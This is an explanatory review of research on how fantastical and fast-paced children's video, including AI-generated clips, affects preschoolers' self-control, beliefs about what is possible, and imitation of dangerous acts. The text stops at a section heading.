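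A fantastical event is one that breaks the laws of the real world, as when a cartoon coyote runs off a cliff and hangs in a cloud before he falls. Angeline Lillard, the University of Virginia psychologist who started this line of research, mostly uses the term for physically impossible events. She counts the cartoon *Arthur*, about an aardvark who goes to school, as realistic because children easily accept humanised animals. Other researchers count talking animals as fantasy, so two studies of "fantastical" video may have tested different things.

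Executive function, which covers working memory, impulse control and switching between rules, develops quickly between ages three and five, and children with stronger executive function tend to do better at school.

### Two tests of executive function

In the head-toes-knees-shoulders task, a child has to do the opposite of what the experimenter says, such as touching their toes when told "touch your head". After a little practice, the child gets ten commands and scores two points for each correct response and one for each mistake they correct themselves. Children who score at least 10 out of 20 go on to a second round that adds knees and shoulders, and those who do well in that go on to a third, in which the rules change. The child has to remember a rule, suppress the obvious movement and, in the third round, switch to a new rule.

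The delay-of-gratification task measures how long a child will wait for a larger snack. The child chooses a snack, and the experimenter puts ten pieces on one plate and two on another, with a bell between them, then leaves the room. If the child waits five and a half minutes for her to return, the child gets the ten pieces. Ringing the bell brings her back at once, but then the child gets only two. The score is the number of seconds before the child rings the bell or starts eating. It is only loosely related to scores on other tests of executive function, so researchers usually analyse it separately.

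### Nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*

In *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television*, Lillard and Peterson (2011) randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to three groups of 20. Two groups watched a cartoon for nine minutes. One saw *SpongeBob SquarePants*, about a sponge who lives under the sea, and the other saw *Caillou*, a realistic cartoon about a young boy. The scene changed completely every 11 seconds on average in *SpongeBob* and every 34 seconds in *Caillou*. The third group drew with crayons and markers. All the children then took the two tests above and two more. In one of these they moved two discs between pegs according to set rules, and in the other they repeated numbers backwards.

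| Test | *SpongeBob* | *Caillou* | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-toes-knees-shoulders, average points | 19.7 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| Waiting for the larger snack, average seconds | 146 | 257 | 242 |
| Children who solved the disc puzzle | 15% | 35% | 70% |
| Numbers backwards, average correct | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The effects were large for nine minutes of television. The *SpongeBob* group waited almost two minutes less than the *Caillou* group (*d* of about 0.8), and the gap on head-toes-knees-shoulders was a *d* of about 0.6. The children's activity before the tests accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in their combined score on the three tests other than waiting, and for 12% of the variation in waiting time.

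On the combined score, the *SpongeBob* group did clearly worse than the drawing group, but its difference from the *Caillou* group was of borderline statistical significance. All three groups did about equally well at repeating numbers backwards, which tests working memory. The *Caillou* viewers did worse than the drawing group on the disc puzzle, which might mean that watching any cartoon impairs performance somewhat compared with drawing, but these two groups did not differ reliably over all the tests.

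The study had no test of executive function before viewing, so with 20 children per group, some of the gap between groups could have been there already. Parents' ratings of attention and reports of weekly viewing were similar across the groups, which makes this less likely. Most of the children were white and from middle-class or upper-middle-class families. Half of the children were tested by someone who did not know what they had watched, and that made no difference to the results.

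The larger problem is that the two cartoons differ in many ways. *SpongeBob* is faster, more fantastical and aimed at older children, and it has no educational purpose. Lillard and Peterson noted that they could not tell which feature had produced the effect or how long it lasted.

### Separating pace from fantasy

Lillard's group then ran three more experiments with young children. The first compared two fast, fantastical cartoons with *Arthur* and with free play. It used complete 11-minute episodes and included 160 children aged four and six. Children scored lower after the fantastical cartoons than after playing, and the *Arthur* group scored in between. The effect was about as strong at six as at four.

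The second experiment is the most important because it varied pace and fantasy separately. Eighty four-year-olds took tests of executive function before and after watching one of four cartoons, each either fast or slow and either fantastical or realistic. The researchers used *Phineas and Ferb* as the fast, realistic cartoon but cut out a talking platypus, apparently because they counted it as fantasy this time. Children did worse after the fantastical cartoons, with a *d* of about 0.5 calculated from the published statistics, but pace made no difference.

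In the third experiment, 60 four-year-olds watched *SpongeBob*, watched *Martha Speaks*, or went through a *Martha Speaks* book with a recorded reading. *Martha Speaks* is a vocabulary programme in which a school desk falls through the floor and flies off. Both groups of viewers did worse on the tests than the book group, so an educational purpose did not prevent the effect. The children did not learn the vocabulary from either the programme or the book.

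| Programme | Intended age | Fast | Impossible events | Lower scores afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SpongeBob SquarePants* | 6–11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Fanboy & Chum Chum* | 6–9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Martha Speaks* | 4–7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Little Einsteins* | 4–6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Phineas and Ferb* | 6–11 | Yes | No | No |
| *Arthur* | 4–8 | No | No | No |
| *Little Bill* | 4–6 | No | No | No |
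| *Caillou* | 3–6 | No | No | No |

Across these eight programmes, the lower scores match impossible events exactly, but not pace. However, eight programmes are few, and they also differ in story, humour and difficulty. Lillard and colleagues say they have not firmly established fantasy as the cause. Another possible explanation is that children struggle with programmes made for older viewers, but the table gives this little support. Scores were lower after *Little Einsteins*, which is for four-year-olds, but not after *Phineas and Ferb*, which is for older children.

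Comparing existing programmes will always leave such doubts, so Kostyrka-Allchorne, Cooper and Simpson made their own films for *Disentangling the effects of video pace and story realism on children's attention*. They filmed an actor reading two picture books, one about a trip to a library and one about a witch on a broomstick with talking animals. Each film had a slow version, with about seven edits per minute, and a fast one, with 17 to 19. Each of the 187 children, aged three and a half to five, watched one of the four versions for five or six minutes. Before and after watching, they did the day-night task, in which a child sees pictures of the sun and the moon and has to call each one by the other's name.

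This time fantasy helped, and children who had heard the witch story got 76% right, compared with 70% for those who had heard the library story (*d* of about 0.3). Pace again had no effect on this test. On a computerised attention test, the fast version made children respond about a tenth of a second sooner, but only when the story was realistic. It isn't clear that responding sooner is a bad thing.

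The two sets of results may not contradict each other. The children who watched the actor heard about a flying broom and saw still drawings of it, whereas the children who watched *SpongeBob* saw impossible things happen. Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues also suggest that thinking about impossible things might make it easier to give an unnatural answer, such as "moon" for the sun, or that the witch story was more motivating. Whatever the explanation, fantasy alone does not reliably weaken self-control. Generated clips are closer to *SpongeBob*, because they show the impossible event.

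### The pooled results

The newest meta-analysis of short-term effects is by Ashley Hinten, Damian Scarf and Kana Imuta. According to Dolan (2025), in *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources*, it treats the two features separately:

- For pace, it pooled 19 studies of 1,431 children aged 1½ to 10 and found no reliable overall effect. Attention and the ability to resist impulses did suffer more from fast pace than skills such as planning.
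- For fantasy, it pooled 16 studies of 1,297 children aged 1½ to 6. Children did worse on tests straight after fantastical video than after realistic video. The average effect was moderate, and neither the child's age nor the length of the video changed it much.

Results varied widely between studies. Some experiments found no effect of fantasy and others found a benefit. Hinten told Dolan that the average difference "was not especially large". She also warned against conclusions such as "SpongeBob SquarePants is bad", because children in these experiments do not choose what they watch, for how long or with whom.

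In an earlier version of this work, a doctoral thesis titled *The short- and long-term effects of television pace and fantasy rates*, Hinten (2021) combined two meta-analyses with a partial replication of the original experiment and concluded instead that any relationships were weak and not statistically significant. The average therefore probably depends heavily on which experiments it includes.

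*The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention* (Namazi and Sadeghi, 2024) reviews much of the same research without averaging the results. It compares 15 experiments with 1,855 children aged two to seven. Findings on pace conflicted. Fantasy had its clearest negative effect on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. In one experiment, fantasy did not affect working memory, which matches the result of the numbers test in the 2011 study. Only seven of the 15 experiments tested the children before viewing.

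The evidence thus points to fantasy rather than pace as the feature that matters, contrary to the common complaint that modern children's video is too fast. Pace may still matter, though. Namazi and Sadeghi describe an experiment in which 70 children aged two to four and a half watched a four-minute film of an actor reading a story. Those who saw the version with more edits moved between toys more often afterwards.

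### A closer match for toddlers

Fantastical cartoons also tend to be visually busier than realistic ones, and that could be what tires children. Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons* by using clips from old *Looney Tunes* cartoons. Each of eight fantastical clips contained one impossible event, such as Daffy Duck multiplying to perform a dance routine, and was paired with an ordinary clip from the same episode. The two sets did not differ reliably in number of cuts or in flicker, the change in brightness from one frame to the next.

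Thirty-six toddlers aged 18 months saw one set on one visit and the other about a week later. Each set lasted 2 minutes 18 seconds and played three times, with a test before the first showing and after each one. In the test, a black dot flashed on one side of the screen, and about a second later a red dot appeared on the other side. When the toddler looked at the red dot, it turned into an animated animal. Over many trials, toddlers learn to ignore the black dot and look to the other side before the red dot appears, which takes some control over an automatic reaction.

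By the last test, the share of trials on which toddlers looked ahead had risen by 45 percentage points with the ordinary clips and by 28 points with the fantastical clips. The gap appeared only in that test, which had usable data from about 25 toddlers, and the effect on learning was small (*d* = 0.2). This study is the best-controlled evidence that impossible events themselves have an effect, and the first for children under two, but the result needs repeating.

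### Overload and its rivals

Lillard and colleagues explain their results by overload. They propose that watching a programme and taking a test draw on the same limited supply of mental resources. By the age of four, children have firm expectations of how objects behave. Ordinary events fit those expectations and take little effort to process, but impossible ones don't, so the child works harder to make sense of them. After 10 or 20 minutes of this, the child has fewer resources left for the test. The idea is close to Fisch's capacity model, except that the strain affects whatever the child does next. If it is right, children should show signs of mental effort during impossible events, their test scores should drop more when there are more such events, and they should recover after a rest.

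Several other explanations would produce similar scores:

- **Arousal.** People think best when they are moderately alert and worse when they are very excited. If that is the cause, a thrilling but realistic video should do the same damage, and heart rate should predict the drop. In one experiment, adults did worse on an attention test after 30 minutes of the film *Doom* than after a tennis match, but the two differ in much besides excitement.
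- **Novelty.** Surprising sights pull the eyes towards them again and again, and the child may go on reacting to whatever appears. This predicts shorter and more frequent looks at parts of the screen, and a weaker effect once the child has seen the events before.
- **Willingness.** Children may be able to do the tests but less inclined to follow an adult's rules after a silly cartoon. A reward for correct answers should then close the gap.

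The evidence is mixed on whether viewing makes children less willing to follow instructions. In a 1973 study, preschoolers who watched *Batman* and *Superman* cartoons over four weeks became less patient and less obedient. But ringing the bell in the snack test breaks no rule, and the toddlers in the *Looney Tunes* experiment had no instructions to follow, so disobedience is unlikely to explain those results. It could still explain some of the gap on tests such as head-toes-knees-shoulders.

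Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues agree with the overload account that fantasy engages executive function, but think that this engagement carries over and improves performance on the next task. They also cite a review that casts doubt on the idea that adults use up their self-control by exercising it, an idea on which the overload account partly rests.

### Attempts to measure the load

To test for overload, researchers have to show that fantastical video demands more effort while children are watching it. *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows* (Li, Hsueh and colleagues, 2020) came closest, with three experiments on Chinese preschoolers. It compared episodes of *Tom and Jerry* containing 46 impossible events with an episode of *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* containing 17. Both videos ran for about 19 minutes and had a similar number of scene changes. In the first experiment,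 with 90 children, the *Tom and Jerry* group scored lower on executive function than the *Mickey* group (*d* = 0.66) and than children who had stayed in class (*d* = 0.76).

The second experiment tracked the eyes of 20 children. Those watching *Tom and Jerry* made more and shorter fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot), which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign of heavier load. But the two cartoons look different, and a busier picture alone could have this effect. When Essex and colleagues matched the clips, fixations lasted equally long with and without impossible events. This result also counts against the novelty account, as does the finding that three showings did not weaken the effect.

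In the third experiment, 20 children wore sensors that use near-infrared light to measure oxygen-rich blood in the front of the brain, an area involved in executive function. Over the first seven minutes, the two groups' levels were about the same overall. After looking at the graph, the researchers divided it into four stretches at the points where the lines crossed, and the *Tom and Jerry* group was reliably higher in two of them. Choosing stretches this way makes it likely that some will differ by chance.

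Lillard and colleagues, who had reported the same recordings earlier, suggested that the *Tom and Jerry* group's activity fell later because the children's processing was overloaded and shut down. If both high and low activity can count as overload, these recordings can't show whether overload occurred. Eye movements and blood flow are also only indirect signs of effort. Essex and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown, so overload remains a plausible explanation for a real but modest effect.

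### Short-form video and children under six

Short-form videos are clips, often less than a minute long, that follow one another in a feed. Zero to Three's *How the attention economy impacts young children* treats them, together with AI slop, as a main threat to this age group. There is hardly any research on how short-form videos affect children under six. The experiments Namazi and Sadeghi reviewed all used television-style programmes or filmed stories lasting 3½ to 40 minutes. The Digital Wellness Lab, a research centre on young people and media, also notes that most of the literature on pace is about television.

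The study of children closest to this age group surveyed the guardians of Thai schoolchildren. Chiencharoenthanakij, Yothamart and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Form Video Media Use Is Associated With Greater Inattentive Symptoms*, found that children who used more short-form video had more symptoms of inattention. The survey was done only once, so the association may arise because inattentive children like such videos more.

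There is much more research on teenagers and adults. esanum's *TikTok and Co* summarises a 2025 review of it and repeats the review's warning that many of the studies are cross-sectional and cannot show causes. Even a firm result from that review would be weak evidence about a three-year-old, because older users scroll for themselves and often have school or work they could neglect, while a toddler usually watches what a parent or the autoplay function puts on.

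### A feed of diving animals

Of the research on older media, these experiments are the closest match for the pool-diving clips, though how close depends on what counts as fantastical. A giraffe that jumps off a board into the water contradicts what we know about giraffes, but it may not break the laws of physics. By Lillard's usual definition it might count as merely odd, whereas an elephant doing gymnastics on a tightrope would be easier to class as impossible. The horse that hatches from an egg is fantastical under any definition.

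A feed of 30-second AI-generated clips with one impossible event each would have about two such events per minute. *Tom and Jerry*, in the Chinese experiments, had about two and a half. The *Looney Tunes* clips were even more like a feed, because they were separate scenes of about 17 seconds with one impossible event in each. Toddlers watched them for seven minutes, the length of about 14 of the 30-second generated clips. A child who has just watched that many might therefore be somewhat worse at waiting or following a rule.

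A single clip, such as one of a giraffe diving, is probably too short to have a measurable effect on self-control. The shortest video in the experiments that Namazi and Sadeghi reviewed lasted three and a half minutes. A feed of these clips isn't especially fast either. If each clip is one continuous scene, the scene changes about as often as in *Caillou*. But each change brings an unrelated scene, and adults remember poorly what follows a cut to something unrelated.

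Impossible events are also common in children's media that isn't AI-generated. Kidscreen's *What are talking animals doing to toddlers' brains?* (2019) reports a study in which 65% of American children's television content contained them. Avoiding them would mean avoiding *Little Einsteins* as well as generated clips. Generated clips could still have a stronger effect if they show impossible events more often or have no story that makes sense of them. Essex and colleagues suspect that videos made for platforms such as YouTube and TikTok are less suited to young children's abilities and may increase any harm. Nobody has tested this, for example by comparing a feed of diving animals with the same feed showing human divers.

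### Whether the effect accumulates

In all these experiments children took the tests straight after viewing or between showings, and none measured how long the drop lasts. Hinten and her co-authors think it is short-lived. Lillard and colleagues suggest that many short drops could add up and disturb the development of executive function, but say this still needs testing.

One argument for lasting harm comes from an experiment on mice. Researchers played cartoon soundtracks to young mice for six hours a day over 42 days, while coloured lights in their cages flashed in time with the sound. Ten days after the exposure ended, the mice were hyperactive, less cautious and worse at mazes than other mice. The experiment shows that heavy sensory stimulation can affect a developing brain. But it included no pictures or events, and the exposure took up a quarter of each day.

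Evidence on children comes mainly from studies that follow them over time. *Kids' screen use linked to long-term attention, self-control problems* (O'Dwyer, 2026) reports on a review by Claire Reid of the University of Auckland in which 81% of 58 studies found at least one negative link between screen use and executive function. That threshold is easy to meet, because a study that makes many comparisons will often find one link by chance. The studies also covered very different kinds of screen use, including gaming in China, according to Inside Government's *Children's screen use linked with long-term difficulties*. A review of children aged two to five, *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, found similar links but noted that the self-control problems may have come before the screen use.

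The links can also be tiny. In a Chinese survey that Lillard and colleagues describe, parents rated their children's executive function three times over a year, on a scale from 15 to 45. Each additional hour of television per week was associated with a score 0.012 points lower, so ten more hours a week would correspond to a score about a tenth of a point lower.

What children watch seems to matter more than how long they watch. Guellai and colleagues report that children who saw more programmes for adults in infancy had weaker executive function at age four, and that watching educational programmes before age three was not linked to attention problems at seven. Neither comparison isolates the effect of impossible events, and most studies of screen time don't record whether programmes contain them.

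For her thesis, Hinten coded the pace and amount of fantasy in the programmes that a group of New Zealand children habitually watched when they were small, and tested whether either predicted their executive function later in childhood. The relationships were weak and not statistically significant. This is the most direct test so far of whether the drop in executive function after a fantastical cartoon builds up over years, and it gives no good reason to think that it does. But it is a single study of television made before AI-generated clips existed, and it could have missed a small effect.

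## Whether children take impossible images to be true

A child who watches a horse hatch from an egg may believe that horses hatch from eggs, even if the child still waits patiently for a snack afterwards. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, raised a similar worry with Lajka, especially about very realistic generated clips and children too young to separate fantasy from reality.

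The worry that children take impossible images to be true combines three possible mistakes. A child watching a video of a horse hatching from an egg might think the horse is physically there. A child who knows it is a picture might still think a horse could hatch from an egg. And a child who believes this while watching might or might not apply the idea later to real horses and eggs.

### Whether the thing is there

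*Video Verité* (Troseth and Pierroutsakos, 2003) reports that 9-month-olds grab at toys on a screen, and *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* reports that babies in the United States and the Ivory Coast grab at pictures on a page. Infants of this age can tell a picture from the real object, so they are probably grabbing to find out what pictures are, not because they think the objects are there.

In *Do young children think of television images as pictures or real objects?*, Flavell, Flavell and colleagues (1990) showed preschoolers films of things like juice pouring into a glass, and asked whether the juice would spill if someone turned the television upside down. Four-year-olds clearly understood that it would not. Among 3-year-olds, 54% gave the right answer for at least six of the eight films, according to Li, Boguszewski and Lillard (2015) in *Can that really happen?*. Flavell and colleagues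 thought that 3-year-olds fail to keep the image and the thing it shows apart in their minds, so a child who says the juice would spill may be talking about juice, not claiming that there is any inside the television.

### Whether it could happen

In another study from Lillard's group, Li and colleagues studied which television events children think are possible. They showed 20 four-second clips from *SpongeBob SquarePants* to 54 Chinese children aged four to six and to 18 adults. Ten clips showed ordinary events, such as a man getting off a bus, and ten showed impossible ones. After each clip, viewers described what had happened, then said whether it could happen in real life and why. The impossible events included a man growing a third arm and coffee turning into a man, similar to the extra limbs and changing bodies in AI-generated clips.

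In a second study, the researchers did the same with *Happy Satellite*, a Chinese programme in which real actors fly on a broom or disappear into a computer. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of ten. A child who guessed would get about five.

| Age | Cartoon, ordinary events | Cartoon, impossible events | Real actors, ordinary events | Real actors, impossible events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
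| 4 years | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 5 years | 8.0 | 9.2 | not tested | not tested |
| 6 years | 9.2 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Adults | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Four-year-olds were good at rejecting impossible cartoon events, and some gave sensible reasons. A 6-year-old explained that coffee can't become a man because "there are no bones in coffee". With the cartoon, the four-year-olds more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting about a third of the ordinary events. With real actors, they rejected ordinary events just as often but also accepted nearly half of the impossible ones. On average, they said they had seen 2.4 of those ten impossible events in real life.

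The contrast matters for generated video because the same software can produce a cartoon horse or a lifelike giraffe. But the two studies used different events, and familiarity may explain part of the gap, since most of the children knew *SpongeBob* and only 8 of 35 had seen *Happy Satellite*. The second study also had only 17 four-year-olds, and their scores varied widely.

In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, children aged three to five judged happy events to be real more often than frightening or angry ones, whether or not the events were possible. AI-generated clips for toddlers are mostly cheerful, which may make them a little easier to believe.

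A giraffe diving into a pool is more odd than impossible, and young children tend to deny that merely unusual things can happen, such as someone keeping a crocodile as a pet (Shtulman, Goulding and Friedman, *Improbable but Possible*). Children under four may not have a firm notion of possibility. In Leahy (2024), *Many preschoolers do not distinguish the possible from the impossible*, most 3-year-olds and many 4-year-olds failed a marble-catching task that required them to distinguish what might happen from what could not. Asking a 3-year-old whether a giraffe could dive may therefore not reveal much.

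On this evidence, most four-year-olds would reject the egg-hatching horse, but many would be guessing whether a lifelike animal doing something absurd was real. YouTube's labelling rule makes the same distinction, requiring creators to disclose generated content that looks realistic and exempting cartoons. But Lajka found that creators don't disclose consistently, and a label doesn't help a child who can't read.

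### What children carry into the real world

A child's judgement about what is on a screen matters mainly if the child uses it later, which psychologists call transfer. In *Learned and Remembered But Rejected*, Bonus and Mares (2015) showed 70 children aged three to five a *Sesame Street* clip about Hispanic culture, including fiestas. The children answered questions about the clip and judged which parts were real. About a week later, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the study asked them to help plan a fiesta.

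The children remembered most of what they had learned, but at every age they had become more sceptical of both the lesson and the fantasy. Children who remembered the lesson were more likely to use it only if they also remembered it as real. This is a problem for educational television, but it is somewhat reassuring about impossible images, because a child who remembers the horse and the egg a week later will probably believe in them less than at first. However, the children saw only one clip, once, from a programme with puppets.

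Stories about animals give more reason for concern. In *Do cavies talk?* (Ganea, Canfield and colleagues, 2014), an experimenter read children picture books about three real but unfamiliar animals: the cavy (a rodent), the oxpecker (a bird) and the handfish. Some books described the animals factually, while others described them as acting like people, such as a mother cavy tucking her babies into bed and talking to them. The drawings were either realistic or showed the animals behaving like people. A second adult then showed the child a photograph of the real animal, said that she knew nothing about it and asked questions such as whether cavies talk or handfish can feel proud. The table shows how often 5-year-olds said the animal had the human trait.

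| What the 5-year-olds saw and heard | Human traits given to the real animal |
|---|---|
| Realistic pictures, factual words | 37% |
| Realistic pictures, human-like words | 60% |
| Human-like pictures, factual words | 44% |
| Human-like pictures, human-like words | 71% |
| No book | 50% |

The words influenced children's beliefs more than the pictures did. Children who saw strange drawings with factual text had about the same beliefs as children without a book, while human-like text made children more likely to think that real animals talk and feel as people do. The rise from 50% without a book to 71% with the fully human-like book fell just short of statistical significance, so part of the difference between books may come from factual text correcting ideas that children already had. Children also learned fewer true facts from books that combined human-like words and pictures.

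The results for television were different. In *The influence of exposure to scientific inaccuracies in children's educational television*, Bonus (2017) had 78 children aged three to five watch versions of a science programme. Those who saw the version that gave human qualities to non-human things explained the science most accurately, and no version led children to explain things in human terms more often. Bonus also analysed 11 children's science programmes and found that a third of the lessons included a misconception. The programmes corrected only half of these, so children's video already contained factual errors before AI-generated clips.

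The clips with animals and letters mostly pair an odd picture with few words, and Ganea's results suggest that such a picture alone does little to change what children think about real animals. A misleading song is more likely to change their ideas. In one generated video that Sullivan (2026) describes in *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media*, cartoon children sing "Red means stop, and green means right". Errors that fit a child's own life may also be harder to notice. The review *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* makes this point about animals that cry when they are sad or sleep under a blanket, and the same could be true of animals at a swimming pool.

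### Infants and the ball that went through a wall

Babies too young to answer questions have expectations about how objects behave. They look longer when a ball seems to pass through a wall than when the wall stops it. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) tested how such surprises affect learning in 110 infants aged 11 months.

An infant watched a toy car or ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a solid wall whose top stuck out above the screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy was either resting against the wall or, by a trick, on the far side of it. After giving the infant ten seconds to look, the experimenter moved the toy up and down while a hidden speaker played a squeak. Finally, the experimenter moved that toy and a new one together while the squeak played again. An infant who had learned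 which toy squeaked should turn towards it.

Infants who had seen a toy pass through a wall then learned something new about the toy, while those who had seen the ordinary outcome showed no sign of learning it. The result was the same when a toy hidden behind one screen turned up behind another. Infants did not learn better about a new toy that the experimenter brought in after the trick, so general excitement can't explain the effect.

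In the last experiment, infants had a minute to play. Those who had seen the toy pass through the wall preferred it to a new toy and tended to bang it, while those who had seen a toy hover in mid-air tended to drop it. Each group seemed to be testing the physical property that its toy had appeared to violate.

These results count against the idea that every impossible image weakens a child's understanding of the world. The infants were surprised only because they already expected walls to stop balls, and they responded by investigating the exception. Stahl and Feigenson did not test whether the infants still expected walls to be solid afterwards, but nothing in the infants' behaviour suggests they had stopped.

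Slightly older children also learn better after impossible events. In *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024), 335 children aged two and three got a toy from a gumball machine, and the experimenter named it a "blick". Later, 60% of the children picked the blick out of three objects if the machine had held no such toy, compared with about 42% if it had, whether the toy was one of 40 or half the toys were like it. Unlikely events did not improve learning, which suggests that seeing a giraffe at a pool would aid learning less than seeing something impossible.

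These findings do not show that generated video is harmless. The events all happened live, with solid toys, and the 11-month-olds could handle the toy afterwards. A child who watches a horse hatch on a tablet cannot bang or drop the horse. The infants also saw a single impossible event while everything else behaved normally, whereas a feed may show one in nearly every clip. Stahl and Feigenson think surprise helps when a child has to look for an explanation. A child who has learned that anything can happen on a screen already has an explanation, so surprise may not help.

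If an impossible event makes a child better at learning the next thing about that object, it should do so whether that thing is right or wrong. In one AI-generated video that Sullivan describes, the letters on the screen don't match the ones in the audio. A surprising picture next to a wrong letter might, in principle, help a child remember the mistake.

Infants are also unlikely to have any expectation that a hatching horse would violate. The toys broke rules about solid objects, their location and their support, which infants seem to grasp very early, but children learn much later that horses are born live. The method also has critics. Such experiments often use small groups, ten infants to a group here, and *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* found no clear general sign of surprise in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds.

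### Hearing the same thing again

Adults are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before, a tendency known as the illusory truth effect. *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development* (Fazio and Sherry, 2020) tested for this effect in 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults. According to their summary for young readers, *How Repetition Affects What Kids and Adults Believe* (2021), listeners were first warned that a voice named Ruby the Robot knew a lot about some things and little about others. Ruby then read 24 statements about nature, half of them false. After about a minute of puzzles, Ruby read those statements again, mixed with 24 new ones, and the listeners said whether each was true.

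All three age groups judged repeated statements to be true more often, even when they already knew the right answer. This gives some support to concerns about false lessons in videos that children replay. The main limits are the small sample, the short delay and the lack of children under five. Younger children did not understand the task, so the study does not show whether 2-year-olds are affected.

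Research on adults suggests how large the illusory truth effect is and how it grows with repetition. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an effect of 0.37, on a scale close to *d*. In Hassan and Barber (2021), *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, participants saw trivia statements up to 27 times. Their belief in the statements kept rising, but it rose most at the second encounter.

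Ye and colleagues discuss two limits on repetition that matter for AI-generated clips. It doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and it may work only if the meaning stays the same each time. A feed that shows a horse hatching, then an elephant on a tightrope, then a mermaid cat doesn't repeat any single claim. But a toddler who asks ten times a day for a song with wrong words about traffic lights hears the same claim each time, and has no reason to find it implausible.

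Ye and colleagues also found that the task people are doing when they first encounter a statement affects how much repetition sways them later, and they suggest encouraging people to judge whether the statement is true at that first encounter. Nobody seems to have tried this with preschoolers and video, but a parent who asks "Could that really happen?" during the first viewing is doing something similar.

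### If video teaches little, it should teach little nonsense

The video deficit is the main argument against the fear that generated videos will give young children false beliefs, because the explanations for it apply to true and false content alike. If a 15-month-old can't use a clear video demonstration with a puppet a day later, the same child should not learn much false physics from a clip of a floating car. So critics who think baby videos teach nothing need another reason to think generated videos teach falsehoods. Likewise, anyone who expects toddlers to learn letters from a good clip has to expect some of them to learn wrong letters from a bad one.

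The argument is weaker for clips that a child replays. Fifteen-month-olds who watched the puppet film six times on each of two days did copy it, so a replayed clip could teach something, true or false. But most generated clips in a feed play only once. The child would have to work out a general rule, such as that animals change shape, from many different examples, which is harder than copying three actions from one film.

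The more closely a picture resembles the real thing, the more readily young children apply what they learn from it, according to Ganea and colleagues' review of picture-book studies. A lifelike clip on a phone won't fool a child the way the window trick in *The medium can obscure the message* did, because the child can still see the phone, but it lacks one of the cues that help children keep cartoons separate from real life. The same realism led 4-year-olds to accept nearly half of the impossible events in *Happy Satellite*.

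Age matters for a similar reason. The video deficit is moderate under three and small afterwards, while children's judgement about what is possible on film seems unreliable until about six. So between three and five, children learn fairly well from video but can't yet reliably tell when a realistic image shows something impossible. The argument holds up best for babies and young toddlers, the main concern in the headlines.

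False facts are a more reasonable worry than false physics. Toddlers see dropped objects fall every day, so they have hundreds of hours of ordinary experience to set against a few minutes of floating cars. Nothing at home corrects a false idea about how giraffes live or how to spell Louisiana, which one generated song about the US states renders as "Louggisslia". Preschoolers are also less likely to check for themselves. SRCD's *Older children more likely to effectively test surprising claims made by adults* cites earlier research that found 4- and 5-year-olds look for more information after a surprising claim less often than children over six do.

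The argument applies only to what children learn and believe, not to the drop in self-control after fantastical cartoons or the prediction that children who grow up with generated video will be worse at spotting fakes later.

### Copying dangerous acts

Some generated clips show dangerous things that are possible in real life. Sullivan describes a crawling baby who swallows whole grapes and eats honey, a teacher eating raw elderberries, and cartoon children who ride in a car without seatbelts and walk in the road with traffic behind them. Carla Engelbrecht, who has made digital products for *Sesame Street* and other children's brands, told Sullivan that children may copy such behaviour.

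This worry requires only that children imitate what they see, not that they believe anything false, since babies really can eat grapes. The evidence that children imitate video is strong. Even 6-month-olds copy what they see on a screen. By 12 months, according to Guellai and colleagues, infants need about twice as many demonstrations from a video as from a person. More of them copy when a parent or the video names the objects or comments on them, and a nursery song that describes each action has a similar effect.

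Toddlers' less efficient copying from video limits how many words they learn from it, but does less to protect them from danger. A toddler who was half as likely to copy running into the road from a video as from a parent would still be at risk. Even rare copying can matter when it could make a child choke and a channel posts about 50 videos a day, as the maker of the car song did on average.

The evidence is indirect. For ethical reasons, the experimenters used toys and harmless actions, and they usually filmed a real person. In Revencu and Csibra's experiment, infants didn't connect a cartoon ball with the boxes in front of them, so they might not copy a cartoon baby as readily as a filmed adult. Toddlers also put grapes in their mouths without being shown, so an experiment would need a baseline group to show that a video increases the number who do. A video is more likely to have an effect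 with seat belts, because a 3-year-old who has always worn one might get the idea of riding without it from a song.

Honey is a different case because it is dangerous mainly in the first year, when babies eat what adults give them, so the viewer who could act on that clip is the parent. In another of Bonus's experiments, 141 parents watched children's science clips and then answered questions their child might ask. They gave more correct facts and fewer misconceptions than parents who had not watched, even when the clip contained errors. That is mildly reassuring, but the errors concerned school science, and a tired parent may take a picture of a smiling baby with a honey jar as a sign that honey is safe for babies.

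## Video that responds to the child and video that does not

A parent who hears a toddler call a horse a cow can correct the mistake at once, while a video keeps playing no matter what the child says. Psychologists use the term "contingent interaction" for exchanges like the parent's, in which the timing and content of the response depend on what the child has just done. The lack of contingent interaction in video is one likely reason for the video deficit, and researchers have tested this by giving toddlers screens that do respond.

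Four situations are easy to confuse:

| Situation | What depends on the child |
|---|---|
| Someone talks with the child, in the room or on a video call | When she responds and what she says |
| Someone sits with the child but talks without reacting | Nothing, although the child has company |
| A video stops until the child taps the screen | When the video continues, but not what comes next |
| A recorded host asks a question and pauses | Nothing, although the host seems to be listening |

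Social presence, the company of another person, therefore doesn't guarantee contingent interaction, and a video call can provide it from far away.

### How a yoked control works

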